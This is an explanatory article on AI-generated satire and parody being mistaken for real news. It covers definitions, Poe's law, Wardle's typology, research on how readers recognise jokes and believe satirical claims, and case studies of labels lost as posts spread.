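# AI-generated satire and comedy that is mistaken for fact

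## What separates satire from a hoax or misinformation

In late March 2024 a Facebook page called The Pumpkin Empress posted AI-generated pictures of a supposed new line at Build-A-Bear Workshop, an American chain where customers make their own teddy bears. The bears wore horns and pentagrams, and the shop staff wore gothic clothes. The post carried the hashtag "relaxitssatire". Ten days later, according to The Decoder's *AI fake images of satanic teddy bears from Build-A-Bear*, the pictures appeared on TikTok without the hashtag, and some users made videos attacking the company. Williams (2024), in *Kids' demonic Build-A-Bear toys nothing more than devilish satire*, found Facebook users sharing the pictures as a sign of the end times. Build-A-Bear had to explain that it did not sell a "Baphomet bear" (Baphomet is a horned figure from occult writing) and had no plans to.

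Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, speech or video from a written request, makes satire easy to produce and easy to mistake for a real photograph or news report. Swindlers and propagandists can use it just as well, and when caught, some claim they were joking.

### The basic terms

Satire uses humour, irony or exaggeration to criticise people, institutions or society. Parody comically imitates a recognisable person, work, brand or format. Much satire uses parody, but parody need not criticise anything. In 2026 a fan used AI to make a Pepsi advert based on a pun between the name of the football manager Pep Guardiola and the Spanish word for yes. The advert had no evident target, and it fooled and charmed thousands of people, according to More About Advertising's *Pep talk*.

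In its *Satire Policy*, the American fact-checking site Lead Stories counts an untrue story as satire if it is funny, if it mocks or criticises people or ideas, and if a reasonable person can tell that it is a joke. The site does not require a disclaimer, but it treats one in a tiny font or a page footer as a possible sign of deception. The reasonable-person test is awkward in a definition because it depends on the reader as well as the work.

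A hoax is a fabrication meant to be believed, at least for a time. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person spreading it, and disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. Usage varies, however. In *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, about six in ten of the 150 academics questioned in the winter of 2022–23 chose a definition of misinformation that left out intent, while four in ten limited the word to material that people spread unintentionally. One practical advantage of the broad definition is that a fact-checker can apply it to a picture without knowing what its maker intended.

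A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that could falsely pass as authentic, though legal definitions differ. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump announcing US ban on Tesla production is fake* (2025) describes a typical one. Days after Trump and Elon Musk fell out in public, somebody used AI to edit a clip of the president so that he appeared to ban the production of Teslas in the United States. The word "deepfake" refers to the method and the likeness, regardless of whether the editor wanted to amuse people, mislead them or both.

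### Intent, belief and origin

People arguing over whether a post is "just satire" or "fake news" tend to conflate three questions: what the maker intended, what the audience believed, and whether AI made the content. Answering one of these does little to answer the others.

In 2023, the Pumpkin Empress posted AI-generated pictures of devilish children's clothes at the retailer Target. Cercone (2023), in *The devil's not in the details; occult images of Target are AI-generated*, traced them to a post whose caption called them "Ai pics" and added "feel free to fall for it". The maker explained in a comment that the joke was on people who had boycotted Target over its supposed satanism. Although the pictures were meant as mockery and openly labelled as AI, a man on TikTok presented them as evidence of an "evil agenda" aimed at children. The intent is less clear than it seems, since the maker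 was evidently pleased when people fell for the pictures.

Outsiders seldom get a comment that explicit. *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), a European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) report on how the EU and very large online platforms (VLOPs) use the term, warns that in many cases it can be impossible to separate intentional from inadvertent deception.

The same satire can fool one audience and not another. In 2012 The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, named the North Korean dictator Kim Jong-un its "Sexiest Man Alive". Hong Kong's Phoenix TV recognised the satire, according to Poynter's *People's Daily takes down Kim Jong-Un sexiest man alive slideshow*. The People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, reported the award as real news with a 55-page photo gallery, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Not just sexy Kim Jong-un*.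 Earlier winners included Bashar al-Assad and the fraudster Bernie Madoff, which might have alerted the editors that the award was a joke.

Satire can be partly human-made and partly AI-generated. The YouTube account DangerousAI published a video in which Trump seems to insult the Ukrainian president's clothes. AAP FactCheck's *Trump's 'Temu Zelenskiy' taunt is an AI deepfake* reproduces the account's notice, which says the owner writes the scripts and uses AI only for the voices. Viewers also mistake human-made work for AI. When the toothbrush company Quip released a surreal advert in March 2026, commenters demanded to know why it was using AI, but Modern Retail's *Quip's latest ad wasn't AI-generated. People were convinced it was* (2026) reported that it had used none.

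Every combination of intent, belief and origin has occurred. One AI joke that audiences took as a joke is the advert for "Energym", a gym where people who have lost their jobs pedal to generate power for AI. *Viral deepfake ad casts Musk, Bezos, and Altman as corpulent overlords* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the advert's aged, heavyset doubles of the three billionaires, who look back on mass unemployment. AI deceptions that work include the adverts for nonexistent gadgets in DW's *How to spot fake AI ads selling unreal products* (2026). A less convincing deception appears in The Journal's *Deepfaked Michael O'Leary appears in scam ad pushing financial platform 'Ryan Chain'*, where the Irish head of Ryanair promises riches in a mangled American accent.

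Some misleading content made without AI has spread widely, while some has been debunked quickly. After the 2017 attack on Westminster Bridge in London, a Russian disinformation account posted a genuine photograph of a Muslim woman walking past a victim and implied that she did not care. The post spread widely, according to First Draft's *Understanding Information disorder*. By contrast, Jestin Coler, who ran invented news stories for American audiences, complained that the ones he aimed at liberals never took off because somebody debunked them within the first two comments. First Draft's *Fake news. It's complicated* repeats his account.

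| Intent and origin | At least some people believed it | The audience mostly saw through it |
|---|---|---|
| Joke, made with AI | Build-A-Bear's "Baphomet bears" | The Energym advert |
| Joke, made without AI | Kim Jong-un's award, at the People's Daily | Kim Jong-un's award, at Phoenix TV |
| Deception, made with AI | Adverts for gadgets that do not exist | The "Ryan Chain" advert |
| Deception, made without AI | The Westminster Bridge post | Coler's stories for liberals |

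The right-hand column is less certain. The "Ryan Chain" advert is there because of its accent, and it may well have fooled somebody.

### News parody and Poe's law

The Beijing Evening News trusted The Onion before the People's Daily did. In May 2002 The Onion reported that Congress would move to Charlotte or Memphis unless it got a new Capitol with better sight lines and more concession stands. The Evening News published this as fact on 3 June, according to Associated Press' *Chinese newspaper mistakenly publishes American humor article* (2002). The story parodied American sports teams, which often threaten to leave town unless they get a new stadium, and The Christian Science Monitor's *US Congress threatens to relocate if new capitol not built* suggests that the editors in Beijing missed the reference. In its apology the Evening News complained that small American newspapers invent odd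 stories to trick people and make money, as the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing Newspaper Retreats, Apologizes for Capitol Gaffe* reported. The editors now knew that the story was false, but they mistook satire for a hoax.

A reader may miss a sports reference because they don't know the sport. A harder case is a joke that looks just like the thing it mocks, even to a reader who knows the subject well. In what is now called Poe's law, Nathan Poe, a member of a Christian web forum, wrote during a 2005 debate on creationism that without "a winking smiley or other blatant display of humor" nobody could parody a creationist so that everyone would get the joke.

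Aikin (2012), in *Poe's Law, group polarization, and argumentative failure in religious and political discourse*, distinguishes several claims that are called Poe's Law. The mildest is that some readers will always mistake parodies of religious extremism for sincere belief, as happens with irony generally. A bolder claim is that for every parody page on the web, there is a sincere page at least as extreme. If so, readers cannot identify a parody from its content unless it carries an overt cue. Aikin clarifies these claims but does not argue that they are true. He gives the example of Landover Baptist, a website that mocks American fundamentalists and prints letters from readers who earnestly correct its theology. He points out that the site links to a shop selling atheist T-shirts, so the joke was not hard to detect, and that its owners probably prefer to publish letters from people who missed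 it.

The claim about evidence fits the Build-A-Bear pictures well. A humour cue is anything that shows the audience a piece is a joke, such as absurdity, tone, the outlet's name or a caption. In a cartoon of a satanic teddy bear, the drawing itself is a cue. A realistic picture of the same bear has only its absurdity, which does little to signal a joke to people who had heard for a year that Target was selling satanic clothes to children.

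Aikin worries that belief in Poe's law harms argument, because people convinced that no caricature of their opponents could be worse than the real thing no longer have a reason to listen to them.

### Wardle's typology and the objection to it

After the American election of 2016, Claire Wardle, a researcher at First Draft, a group that trained journalists to check online material, tried to replace the phrase "fake news" with more exact terms. In a 2017 article she sorted misleading content into seven types: satire or parody, false connection (headlines or pictures that do not match the story), misleading content, false context (genuine material in a wrong setting), imposter content, manipulated content and fabricated content. Reporters Without Borders' *Types of Disinformation Online* reproduces her entry for satire: "No intention to cause harm, but has the potential to fool".

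Wardle arranged the types on a scale that loosely measures intent to deceive, but included satire because people might be fooled into believing it. This mixing of intent with belief led to a dispute.

A number of people told First Draft that satire did not belong in its catalogue of polluted information. Their objection is understandable, because starting the list with comedy implies that comedians are mildly dishonest and gives officials who dislike being mocked a respectable term for dismissing satire. In the survey of 150 academics, 77% also disagreed that satirical and parodical news is misinformation. The EU's code on disinformation for online platforms excludes satire and parody from its definition of disinformation. That code has been part of the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *The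 Code of Practice on Disinformation*.

About 73% of the academics in the same survey agreed that deepfakes are misinformation. A realistic AI video that mocks a chief executive is both satire and a deepfake, so the two majority views conflict on whether it is misinformation.

In the later First Draft guide, Wardle replies that intelligent satire is a form of art, but that its meaning can be lost as it spreads. The first people to see a satirical post often understand it. As others reshare it, they lose the connection to the person who made the joke, and more of them take it literally. One of her examples is a story from Le Gorafi, a French satirical site, that Emmanuel Macron felt dirty after touching poor people's hands. Partisan Facebook pages combined the claim with footage of Macron wiping his hands on a factory visit, and a worker at another factory then challenged him to shake his "dirty"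 hand. On this reading, the entry for satire describes an effect and implies no wrongdoing by Le Gorafi.

That is a sound defence of the entry as Wardle worded it. Her other argument, that some people call rumours satire to get them past fact-checkers, supports her case less, because those people intend to deceive and belong at the far end of her scale. Lead Stories has a workable answer to the Le Gorafi problem. When another site copies a satirical article and presents it as real, Lead Stories rates the copy false.

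### What one person can now make

A text generator can write a mock news story in the style of a particular newspaper, with quotations and a plausible spokesman. Much earlier programs could imitate academic prose grammatically, but what they wrote was usually meaningless. An image generator can turn a one-sentence description into something that looks like a photograph. Voice generators can read any script in an imitation of a real person's voice, and video generators can produce scenes with people in them. One user can combine all of these in an evening.

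Jan De Loore, one of the two founders of the Belgian agency behind the Energym advert, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he can now do alone, or with a very small team, work that once took a large team and a lot of money. He still leaves the scripts and ideas to humans. De Loore has worked in advertising for 15 years, so his experience may be a better guide to what a skilled person can do than to what a beginner would produce.

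AI-generated comedy can have an ordinary subject. An anonymous creator used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make videos of residents in Halloween costumes at the fictional "Basin Creek retirement village". According to PolitiFact, one clip drew 1.9 million likes on Instagram, and the account linked to a gift shop selling village T-shirts for $29.99.

### AI labels, satire labels and provenance marks

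An AI label is a visible or audible notice that AI made or altered the content. A satire label is a notice that the content is a joke and its claims are not factual, whether the content is a hand-drawn cartoon or a generated video. A provenance mark is a watermark or cryptographically signed metadata (information stored with the file) that lets software trace how the file was made.

The Pumpkin Empress tried different kinds of notice. The hashtag on the Build-A-Bear post labelled it as satire but didn't mention AI. The Target caption disclosed the use of AI, but invited readers to be fooled instead of labelling the post as satire. According to The Dispatch's *Images of Satanist Schooling in Libraries Are Digitally Generated*, the maker edited a post with pictures of satanic story hours in libraries to add that AI had created them, that the children were not real and that "this never happened".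 Readers of that note learn that the event is false, but not that it is a joke.

An AI label does not by itself show that content is false, since companies use AI to make honest adverts for real products. Content made without AI can also be false. In October 2026, Lead Stories' *Video Of AI Recruiter Job Interview With AI Agent Representing Applicant* (2026) explained that a chaotic interview between two AI agents was a parody, which its creator described as "staged, but not scripted".

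The Basin Creek videos carried different notices in different places. Sora puts a visible watermark on its output, which works as an AI label for viewers who recognise it, but the creator removed it before posting the clips elsewhere, according to PolitiFact. The TikTok description called the village a "fictional world" but did not mention AI. On Instagram, a community note, which is a correction written by users, added that the videos were made with AI. The gift shop's website did not mention that the village was fictional, and customers saw a pop-up saying that their purchases would help keep Basin Creek running.

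Provenance marks can be accurate without showing that a video is a joke. If actors stage a parody on camera, signed metadata can correctly trace the file to that camera, but a viewer will still need someone to explain that the scene was an act.

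## How readers recognise a joke, and how generated satire loses the clues

When nobody says that a post is a joke, readers have to work it out. They look at who published it, ask whether the claim could be true, notice anything exaggerated or out of place, and decide what the maker meant. They don't always follow that order, and a reader who recognises The Onion's name can skip the other steps.

### How recognition works and where it fails

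The source is the quickest clue, but it only helps readers who know the outlet. The editors in Beijing who reprinted The Onion didn't know it, so they had to judge its stories on their content. Many satirical websites also copy the look and tone of news sites, as the communication researchers Garrett, Bond and Poulsen point out in *Too many people think satirical news is real* (Ohio State News).

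A reader who doesn't know the source can ask whether a story is plausible. The Babylon Bee, a conservative American satirical site, once reported that Donald Trump had put Joe Biden in charge of airport security because of his skill at "getting inappropriately close to people". Few readers would believe that. The Onion's report that John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, had called an attack on two Saudi oil tankers "an attack on all Americans" is harder to dismiss, because he might well have said it. A reader needs a good sense of how officials normally talk to doubt the quotation, and someone who already thinks Bolton is a warmonger has even less reason to doubt it.

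The reader must next notice the incongruity. *Reverse-Engineering Satire, or "Paper on Computational Humor Accepted Despite Making Serious Advances"* (West and Horvitz, 2019) summarises the linguist Victor Raskin's influential theory of how this works. A funny text fits two "scripts", which are concepts together with the things people associate with them, and the two scripts clash. For instance, one may be possible and the other impossible. The reader starts with the literal meaning, realises that it can't be right, and looks for another meaning that explains the words. A reader who lacks one of the scripts, as the Beijing editors did with the stadium joke, never notices a clash.

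A reader's language background can also make satire harder to understand. *Investigating satirical discourse processing and comprehension* (2019) describes an experiment in which 61 people, 32 of them non-native speakers of English, read reports from The Onion and the science news site Science Daily and wrote down what each one meant. Language background significantly affected how well they understood the satire. Age may also matter. *Examining the Online Processing of Satirical Newspaper Headlines* (Skalicky and Crossley, 2019) found that older people took longer to read headlines from The Onion, though they may just have been reading more carefully.

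Finally, the reader has to judge intent. In the experiment with 61 readers, how sincere a text seemed also affected comprehension. The comedian Stephen Colbert spent years playing a conservative pundit on his own television show. Researchers found that conservatives regularly took the performance for his real opinions, according to Ohio State News. Those viewers knew whose programme they were watching but misjudged his intent.

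### How few words carry the joke

West and Horvitz wanted to find the exact words that make a satirical headline funny. Few people can turn a serious headline into a good joke, but most can do the reverse, so the researchers built an online game called Unfun.me. Players changed a headline from The Onion as little as possible to try to make other players believe that a serious outlet had published it.

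Players earned √(r × s) for each edit, scaled up to a maximum of 1,000 points. Here r was the average probability other players gave that the edited headline was real, and s measured how much of the original survived. To calculate s, the number of words inserted, deleted or substituted was divided by the length of the longer version, and the result was subtracted from one. An edit therefore scored zero if nobody believed it or if it had nothing in common with the original.

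One player changed the headline "BP ready to resume oil spilling" by replacing "spilling" with "drilling". This changes one word of six, so s is 5/6. If the other players had rated the edited headline 90% likely to be real on average, the score would have been √(0.9 × 5/6), or about 870 points. The edited version could pass as ordinary business news. To get the original joke, a reader has to know that a BP well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for months in 2010, and realise that no company announces a spill as a plan. The two words look and sound alike, so someone skimming the headline could easily mistake one for the other.

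Players produced 2,801 edited versions of 1,191 headlines. A third of the versions differed from the original by a single word, and 69% by three words or fewer. Among the versions that at least two people rated, 36% seemed serious to most of their raters, while 32% still seemed satirical to most of them. Some headlines were so absurd that even a long edit could not make them sound serious.

When a successful edit replaced a single phrase, that phrase was a noun phrase 89% of the time, and the last phrase in the headline was especially likely to change. Most of these jokes rely on what West and Horvitz call a false analogy. For example, Pepsi and Bordeaux wine are both popular drinks, but only Bordeaux has vintages. "2018 Bordeaux vintage benefits from outstanding grape harvest" is ordinary wine news, but it becomes satire when "Bordeaux" is changed to "Pepsi" and "grape" to "high-fructose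 corn".

A joke that depends on one noun at the end of a headline is easily lost. A phone preview may cut the noun off, a translator may tone it down, and a person retelling the story may unconsciously replace it with a more sensible word. Software can also remove a joke. *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) describes how language models, the text generators behind chatbots, edited the jokes out of satirical headlines. In "Scientists Discover Delicious New Species", deleting "Delicious" is enough.

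West and Horvitz also sorted the jokes by type of clash. In 64% of them the clash was between possible and impossible, in 28% between normal and abnormal, and in 8% between actual and non-actual. The type of clash affects plausibility because a reader can reject an impossible claim just by thinking about it, but needs some knowledge of the world to reject one that is abnormal or merely untrue.

The game also included unedited headlines. Most raters mistook 8% of the satirical ones for real news, including "Baltimore looking for safer city to host Super Bowl parade", and 10% of the real ones for satire. The players knew that some of the headlines were jokes, but people scrolling through a feed are not told this.

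### Who believes claims from The Onion and The Babylon Bee

In 2019 Garrett, Bond and Poulsen measured belief in satirical claims circulating at the time. Every two weeks for six months, they chose ten false political stories with especially many likes, shares and comments on Facebook. They summarised each in a plain statement and asked a panel of Americans recruited by the polling company YouGov to rate it from 1 ("definitely false") to 4 ("definitely true"). Of the 120 claims, 48 came from satirical sites.

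The panel started with 1,204 people, and between 801 and 908 of them took part in each later round. The team's fuller analysis, *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, covers the 480 Democrats and Republicans who answered all the relevant questions. On average, 7% called a satirical claim "definitely true", compared with 9% for false claims from other sources. The figure for individual satirical claims ranged from under 3% to about 16%.

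Some of these people may not have believed what they ticked, since partisans sometimes endorse a claim just because it suits their side. In a later survey, the researchers made up false statements that were not circulating anywhere, and about 4% of participants still called them definitely true. Subtracting that 4% gives a rough estimate that 3% of people sincerely believed the average satirical claim, and about 12% believed the most convincing one. These estimates count only people who said they were certain. The average rating for satirical claims was 2.35, only slightly below the midpoint of 2.5, so many people must have chosen one of the middle answers instead of rejecting the claim outright.

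The survey included 23 claims from The Babylon Bee, and Ohio State News reports that at least 15% of Republicans confidently believed eight of them. One of the most widely believed was an invented remark about Jews that the site attributed to Ilhan Omar, a Democratic congresswoman. *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* reports that 20% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats called it definitely true. The nine claims from The Onion fooled Democrats more often than Republicans, though Democrats were slightly less likely to believe them than Republicans were to believe the Bee's. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain of The Onion's claim that Kellyanne Conway, a White House counsellor, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

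Participants' ratings depended more on whether a claim helped or hurt their own party than on whether it had started as a joke. Compared with neutral claims, they rated claims that helped their party 0.10 points higher and claims that hurt it 0.24 points lower. A satirical origin lowered the rating by only 0.07 points.

However, the participants never saw the satire itself. One headline joked that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez claimed not to speak English when confronted with details of her own climate plan. Participants read a flat statement that she had done this to avoid questions, without the outlet's name, a picture or any comic phrasing. Ohio State News describes the results as a failure to recognise satire, but the results don't show how many readers of The Babylon Bee miss the joke, or how many participants had seen the original stories. They measure belief in a satirical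 claim after all the humour cues have been removed, which is roughly how somebody would hear the story from a friend.

### What generation removes

Satire made by hand usually shows signs of how it was made. Viewers can see that a comedian is impersonating a president, and a cut-and-paste photograph tends to have crooked edges. Generated voices and pictures lack these clues, even if the maker wasn't trying to hide anything.

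False text may be a bigger problem than realistic pictures, however. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* summarises a June 2026 report by the IPIE, an international panel on the information environment, which drew on 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants. The report concluded that people now often find false AI-written text more credible than true information, even as they get better at spotting fake images. PsyPost's *homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that such videos may work no better than plain-text misinformation.

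A mock news report needs convincing news prose, which used to take some skill to write. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on articles by humans and by six language models. The participants could not reliably tell which articles a machine had written, even when the model had only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and could run on a good home computer. People who said they knew the subject judged more accurately, while political orientation made no significant difference.

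Generated text is also easy to produce in bulk. For *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?* (2025), researchers had 14 small models write 28,000 fake headlines, and most of the models almost never refused. One of them, Llama 3.1, produced both a partly capitalised warning about a robot uprising and a sober headline about a carbon capture project in rural Montana. Most readers would notice the exaggeration in the first, but the second could appear in any local newspaper.

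The Onion's writers came up with about 600 headlines a week and accepted 16, according to West and Horvitz. Someone with a text generator can produce 600 and post them all in an afternoon, from a new account that no reader has learned to associate with jokes. Most won't be very funny, and a false headline that isn't funny has no incongruity for the reader to notice.

### How well models write humour

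Models could already write passable satire by 2024. *Think you're funny?* (Gersema, 2024) describes a University of Southern California psychology study in which researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 for new headlines in the style of The Onion and compared them with real ones from The Onion's local news section, whose topics are more timeless. Despite its title, Chortle's *chatgpt writes funnier jokes than humans* (2024) reports that students rated The Onion's headlines slightly funnier on average, at 2.49 against 2.37 for ChatGPT's. According to New Atlas, 48.8% of the students preferred The Onion's headlines, 36.9% preferred ChatGPT's and the rest had no preference.

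Humour that relies on a stereotype can make satire easier to believe. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) compares serious headlines with satirical ones by three older models. An AI evaluator found stereotypes in 18% of ChatGPT 3.5's satirical headlines and 14% of GPT-4's, but in about 9% of the serious ones. For all three models, stereotypes were more common in the headlines that human raters found funny. A reader who shares the stereotype may see nothing exaggerated in the joke. However, the evaluator may be unreliable, since it also classed more than 80% of the serious headlines as toxic.

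The more recent *HumorRank* (2026) ranks nine models by having AI judges compare their jokes two at a time. Two judges produced almost the same ranking, disagreeing about the order of only two of the 36 pairs of models. Good jokes depended more on techniques such as incongruity, conciseness and escalation than on model size. Specially trained models matched much larger ones, which helps anyone who wants to produce satire cheaply.

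*HumorGen* (2026) examines which jokes win such contests, using jokes that models wrote in response to news headlines. Incongruity appeared in 85% of the winning jokes. A well-placed punchline appeared in 96%, which fits what West and Horvitz found about the ends of headlines. Only 12% of the winners used deadpan delivery, as The Onion does. Among the losing jokes, 22% explained too much, so spelling out a joke to help confused readers may spoil it for everybody else.

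These rankings are a rough guide to what people find funny. In *HumorGen*, three human evaluators agreed on only about a third of the pairs, and the AI judge matched their consensus on 58%. The contests also measured only how good the jokes were, not whether anybody mistook one for fact.

### Belief in AI-written news and invented answers

In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) tested belief in AI-written news by surveying about 27,000 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each person read eight short news items about the war in Ukraine, four true and four false. In each set of four, people had written two items and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had produced the other two, including the pictures. The participants did not know which was which.

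Participants rated 57% of the true items and 34% of the false ones as mostly or completely real. They gave those ratings to 47% of the AI-written items and 44% of the human-written ones, so AI authorship made little difference. People who did well on a test of whether they stop to check their first intuition were better at separating true from false, but AI authorship had a minimal effect in every group. GPT-4o elaborated on existing falsehoods from headlines the researchers supplied, so the experiment did not test how convincing the model's own inventions would be.

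*LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) came closer to parody, because it attributed invented answers to real people. The researchers collected 520 answers that politicians and other public figures had given on Question Time, a BBC debate programme. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model, each question and the opening paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article, and asked it to answer as that person. A representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers without knowing that a model had written some of them.

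The participants found the invented answers more authentic than the real ones. When they saw one answer at a time, the effect size was 0.55, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that the invented answer is always rated higher. When they saw both answers side by side, it fell to 0.28. The real speakers were answering live on television, and some participants suggested that this put them at a disadvantage against polished text.

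The participants paid attention to who was supposed to be speaking, since their ratings dropped when the researchers attached a real answer to the wrong person. But they were poor at noticing when an invented answer departed from what the speaker had said. They judged about half of the invented answers to differ in content from the originals, and Herbold and colleagues estimate that around 13% of invented answers took a different position. Answers that differed in content seemed no less authentic.

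Neither study tested satire. The items about Ukraine were ordinary true and false news, and the Question Time answers were imitations without comic exaggeration. The studies are still relevant to satire because they show how credible a generated imitation is before anyone adds a joke. If a plain imitation of a minister sounds more like the minister than the real one does, the audience has to rely almost entirely on the exaggeration to recognise the joke.

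The experiments that did use satire measured other things. The students who compared ChatGPT with The Onion rated how funny the headlines were, and the studies of comprehension used satire written by people. In *Modeling Satirical Uptake Using Discourse Processing Methods*, Skalicky (2022) timed people as they read satirical and serious articles that differed only slightly, and used the reading times and the readers' familiarity with news genres to predict how sincere and how funny they found each article. Repeating this with generated articles, and also asking readers whether the events had happened, would measure how often AI satire deceives people.

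## How jokes about companies, officials and events come to circulate as news

In October 2026 an AI-generated video of Susan Dell, the wife of the computer billionaire Michael Dell, dancing in a red dress was posted as a joke and, twelve days later, presented as real. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of Susan Dell Dancing Was AI-Generated* (2026) traces it to an Instagram account devoted to AI "hyperrealism". The first post carried an AI label and a Spanish caption that named the video generator and joked about aliens getting ready for Halloween. A week later another Instagram account reposted the video with a Portuguese caption, which said that it was made with AI and imagined how Dell would look if a conspiracy theory about her reptilian ancestry were true. On 28 October an account on X posted it with the English caption "OMG, this isn't AI. something broke her!!!"

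The Spanish and Portuguese posts identified the video as artificial, but the English post described it as real. The video still showed the names of both Instagram accounts, one of them blurred, so a suspicious viewer could have found the originals. It is unclear whether the person who wrote the English caption believed it.

### What a joke loses on the way

The first people to see a joke usually have several cues that it is one. Followers know the account and its earlier posts, they can read the caption, and they see other people laughing in the replies. Few of these cues are in the picture or video itself, so most are lost when someone reposts it elsewhere.

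The first context a joke loses is the account's description. X and Instagram show it on the profile page, but a post in a feed appears with little more than a name and a small picture. A stranger who never opens the profile won't learn that the account calls itself satire, even when the post is the unaltered original.

A screenshot of a post can leave out the profile, the replies and, if the original was a video, the sound and movement. Full Fact's *Fake crash picture shared with false claims it shows satellite brought down* describes a still from an AI-generated video of a crashed space station. The video's caption said "don't worry, it's all AI-generated", and the account regularly posted imaginary crashes of planes, helicopters and space shuttles. People who saw only the still had neither the caption nor the account's history. Full Fact doesn't report that the maker meant the video as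 comedy, but a screenshot of a joke loses the same information.

Cropping an image can remove a watermark or the name of a satirical outlet, since these often appear at the edge of the frame. People may crop a picture just to fit a screen, without meaning to mislead anyone.

A joke can start to circulate as news when someone reposts it with a new caption. Earlier in October, an Instagram creator who had repeatedly mocked Susan Dell posted an AI-generated image of her with the characters of the American cartoon South Park. Lead Stories' *'South Park' Did NOT Tease A Susan Dell Episode* (2026) found the same image on X, where an account claimed that Dell was "raging" about an upcoming episode and added invented messages from her and from the show. Hardly anyone would mistake the image for a photograph, but the new caption made it look like evidence of a quarrel that never happened.

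Translation can remove wordplay and tone, and a notice doesn't help people who can't read its language. Instagram translates captions automatically, but the caption is lost when someone copies the video to another platform. The dancing video still had an AI notice after it spread from Spanish to Portuguese because the second account wrote its own. The Halloween joke was lost when it moved between languages.

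When an influencer, a public official or a news outlet shares the joke, readers judge it by the reputation of whoever passed it on. Someone who would doubt it from an unknown account may believe it from a newspaper or a city government. These steps can happen in any order, and one repost can combine several.

### How quickly a label can disappear

If a joke starts with a satire label, each repost keeps the label with probability 0.7, and a lost label never comes back, then the probability that a copy still has the label after a chain of n reposts is 0.7ⁿ. That is 70% after one repost, 49% after two, about 34% after three and less than 3% after ten. The 0.7 is an assumption, and the true figure must depend heavily on where the label is. A notice across the middle of a picture is hard to lose, but a screenshot rarely includes a notice in the account's description.

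Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that reposts are independent, but people copy from each other. When a popular account drops the label, copies of its post start without one. Accounts also differ enormously in audience size. Suppose ten people repost a joke directly from its maker, and seven of them keep the label. Nine of the ten have 10,000 viewers each, and the tenth has a million. If the tenth person keeps the label, 97% of viewers see it. If the tenth person drops it, only 6% do, although 70% of the copies carry the label in both cases.

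Platforms and users can also put a label back, which the calculation ignores.

### Companies

On 17 June 2026 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, spoke at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. The next day an Instagram account called bpd.news posted what looked like a magazine cover, with a headline reporting that Bezos wanted data centres to have priority over people for water. The caption quoted a longer speech from "a recent tech symposium" and described an online "firestorm" over the remarks. Lead Stories' *Jeff Bezos Did NOT Say Water Should Be Prioritized For Data Centers* (2026) found that the account's description included the words "It's a joke", while its profile picture imitated the BBC logo. Someone scrolling their feed would see the imitation logo but not the disclaimer.

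At least one news website reported the quotation as fact. Bezos had just spoken at a technology conference, as a reporter who checked would have found. Like The Onion's invented quotation from John Bolton, the invented quotation exaggerates an attitude that many readers already attribute to the speaker. Lead Stories checked it by searching a transcript of the 49-minute session, in which the word "water" came up three times in other contexts, and then watching the recording. It published its correction on 15 October, almost four months after the joke. Lead Stories does not say whether AI was used to make the cover or the quotation.

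The fake Nike advert of September 2026 began as a joke about the stock market. On 4 September S&P Global announced that Nike would leave the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. Three days later an X user posted an AI-generated advert with the actress Sydney Sweeney and the slogan "Buy the stock. Just do it." American Eagle's shares had jumped in 2025 when Sweeney advertised its jeans, so the joke was presumably that Nike needed her to rescue its own share price. The post carried a "Made with AI" label, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Ad Featuring Sydney Sweeney In Nike Branding Is AI-Generated* (2026).

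On 8 September the X account wallstmemes posted another version. The joke was now in the caption, an imaginary exchange between Nike's finance chief and its chief executive about leaving the index. The text on the picture called Sweeney a "Nike Athlete" and no longer mentioned the stock, so without the caption it could pass for a real advert. Lead Stories published its fact check the next day, after finding no sign of such a campaign in Nike's press releases. It does not say whether this version had an AI label.

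In November an X account called PalantirLetter posted a picture of the actresses Margaret Qualley and Madelyn Cline and the singer Sabrina Carpenter as an apparent advert for Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. The caption gave their names followed by "for Palantir", like a credit in a fashion magazine. Lead Stories found that the picture was a real photograph that Cline had posted in June, taken on the set of Carpenter's music video "House Tour" (*FAKE Palantir Ad Shows Margaret Qualley, Madelyn Cline, Sabrina Carpenter*, 2026). Somebody had added Palantir's branding, and Lead Stories reports no use of AI. The account's description calls all its posts "strictly satire".

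Checking the Palantir picture for distorted hands or an AI watermark would not help, and could even reassure a viewer, because the women really did pose together. Finding the original photograph resolves the question, but this method is less useful for a fully generated advert, which has no original.

There is little evidence that people believed either advert. A fact-check shows that a claim was circulating, but fact-checkers seldom know how many readers believed it.

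A much better-known joke about a company was made without AI. On 10 November 2022, an account with the name and logo of the drug company Eli Lilly announced on Twitter, now X, "We are excited to announce insulin is free now." The account had a blue tick. Twitter had previously given ticks only to accounts whose owners it had checked, but had just begun selling them for $8 a month. Snopes reports that the account's description clearly identified it as a parody. But its handle replaced one "l" in "Lilly" with a capital "I", which looks almost identical on a screen. The tweet drew nearly 20,000 retweets, quotes and likes.

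Eli Lilly apologised from its real account late that afternoon, according to 340B Report, a publication on drug pricing. Later that day, Twitter added a notice that the fake account was an impersonation. Twitter removed the fake tweet after about eight hours, according to *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023).

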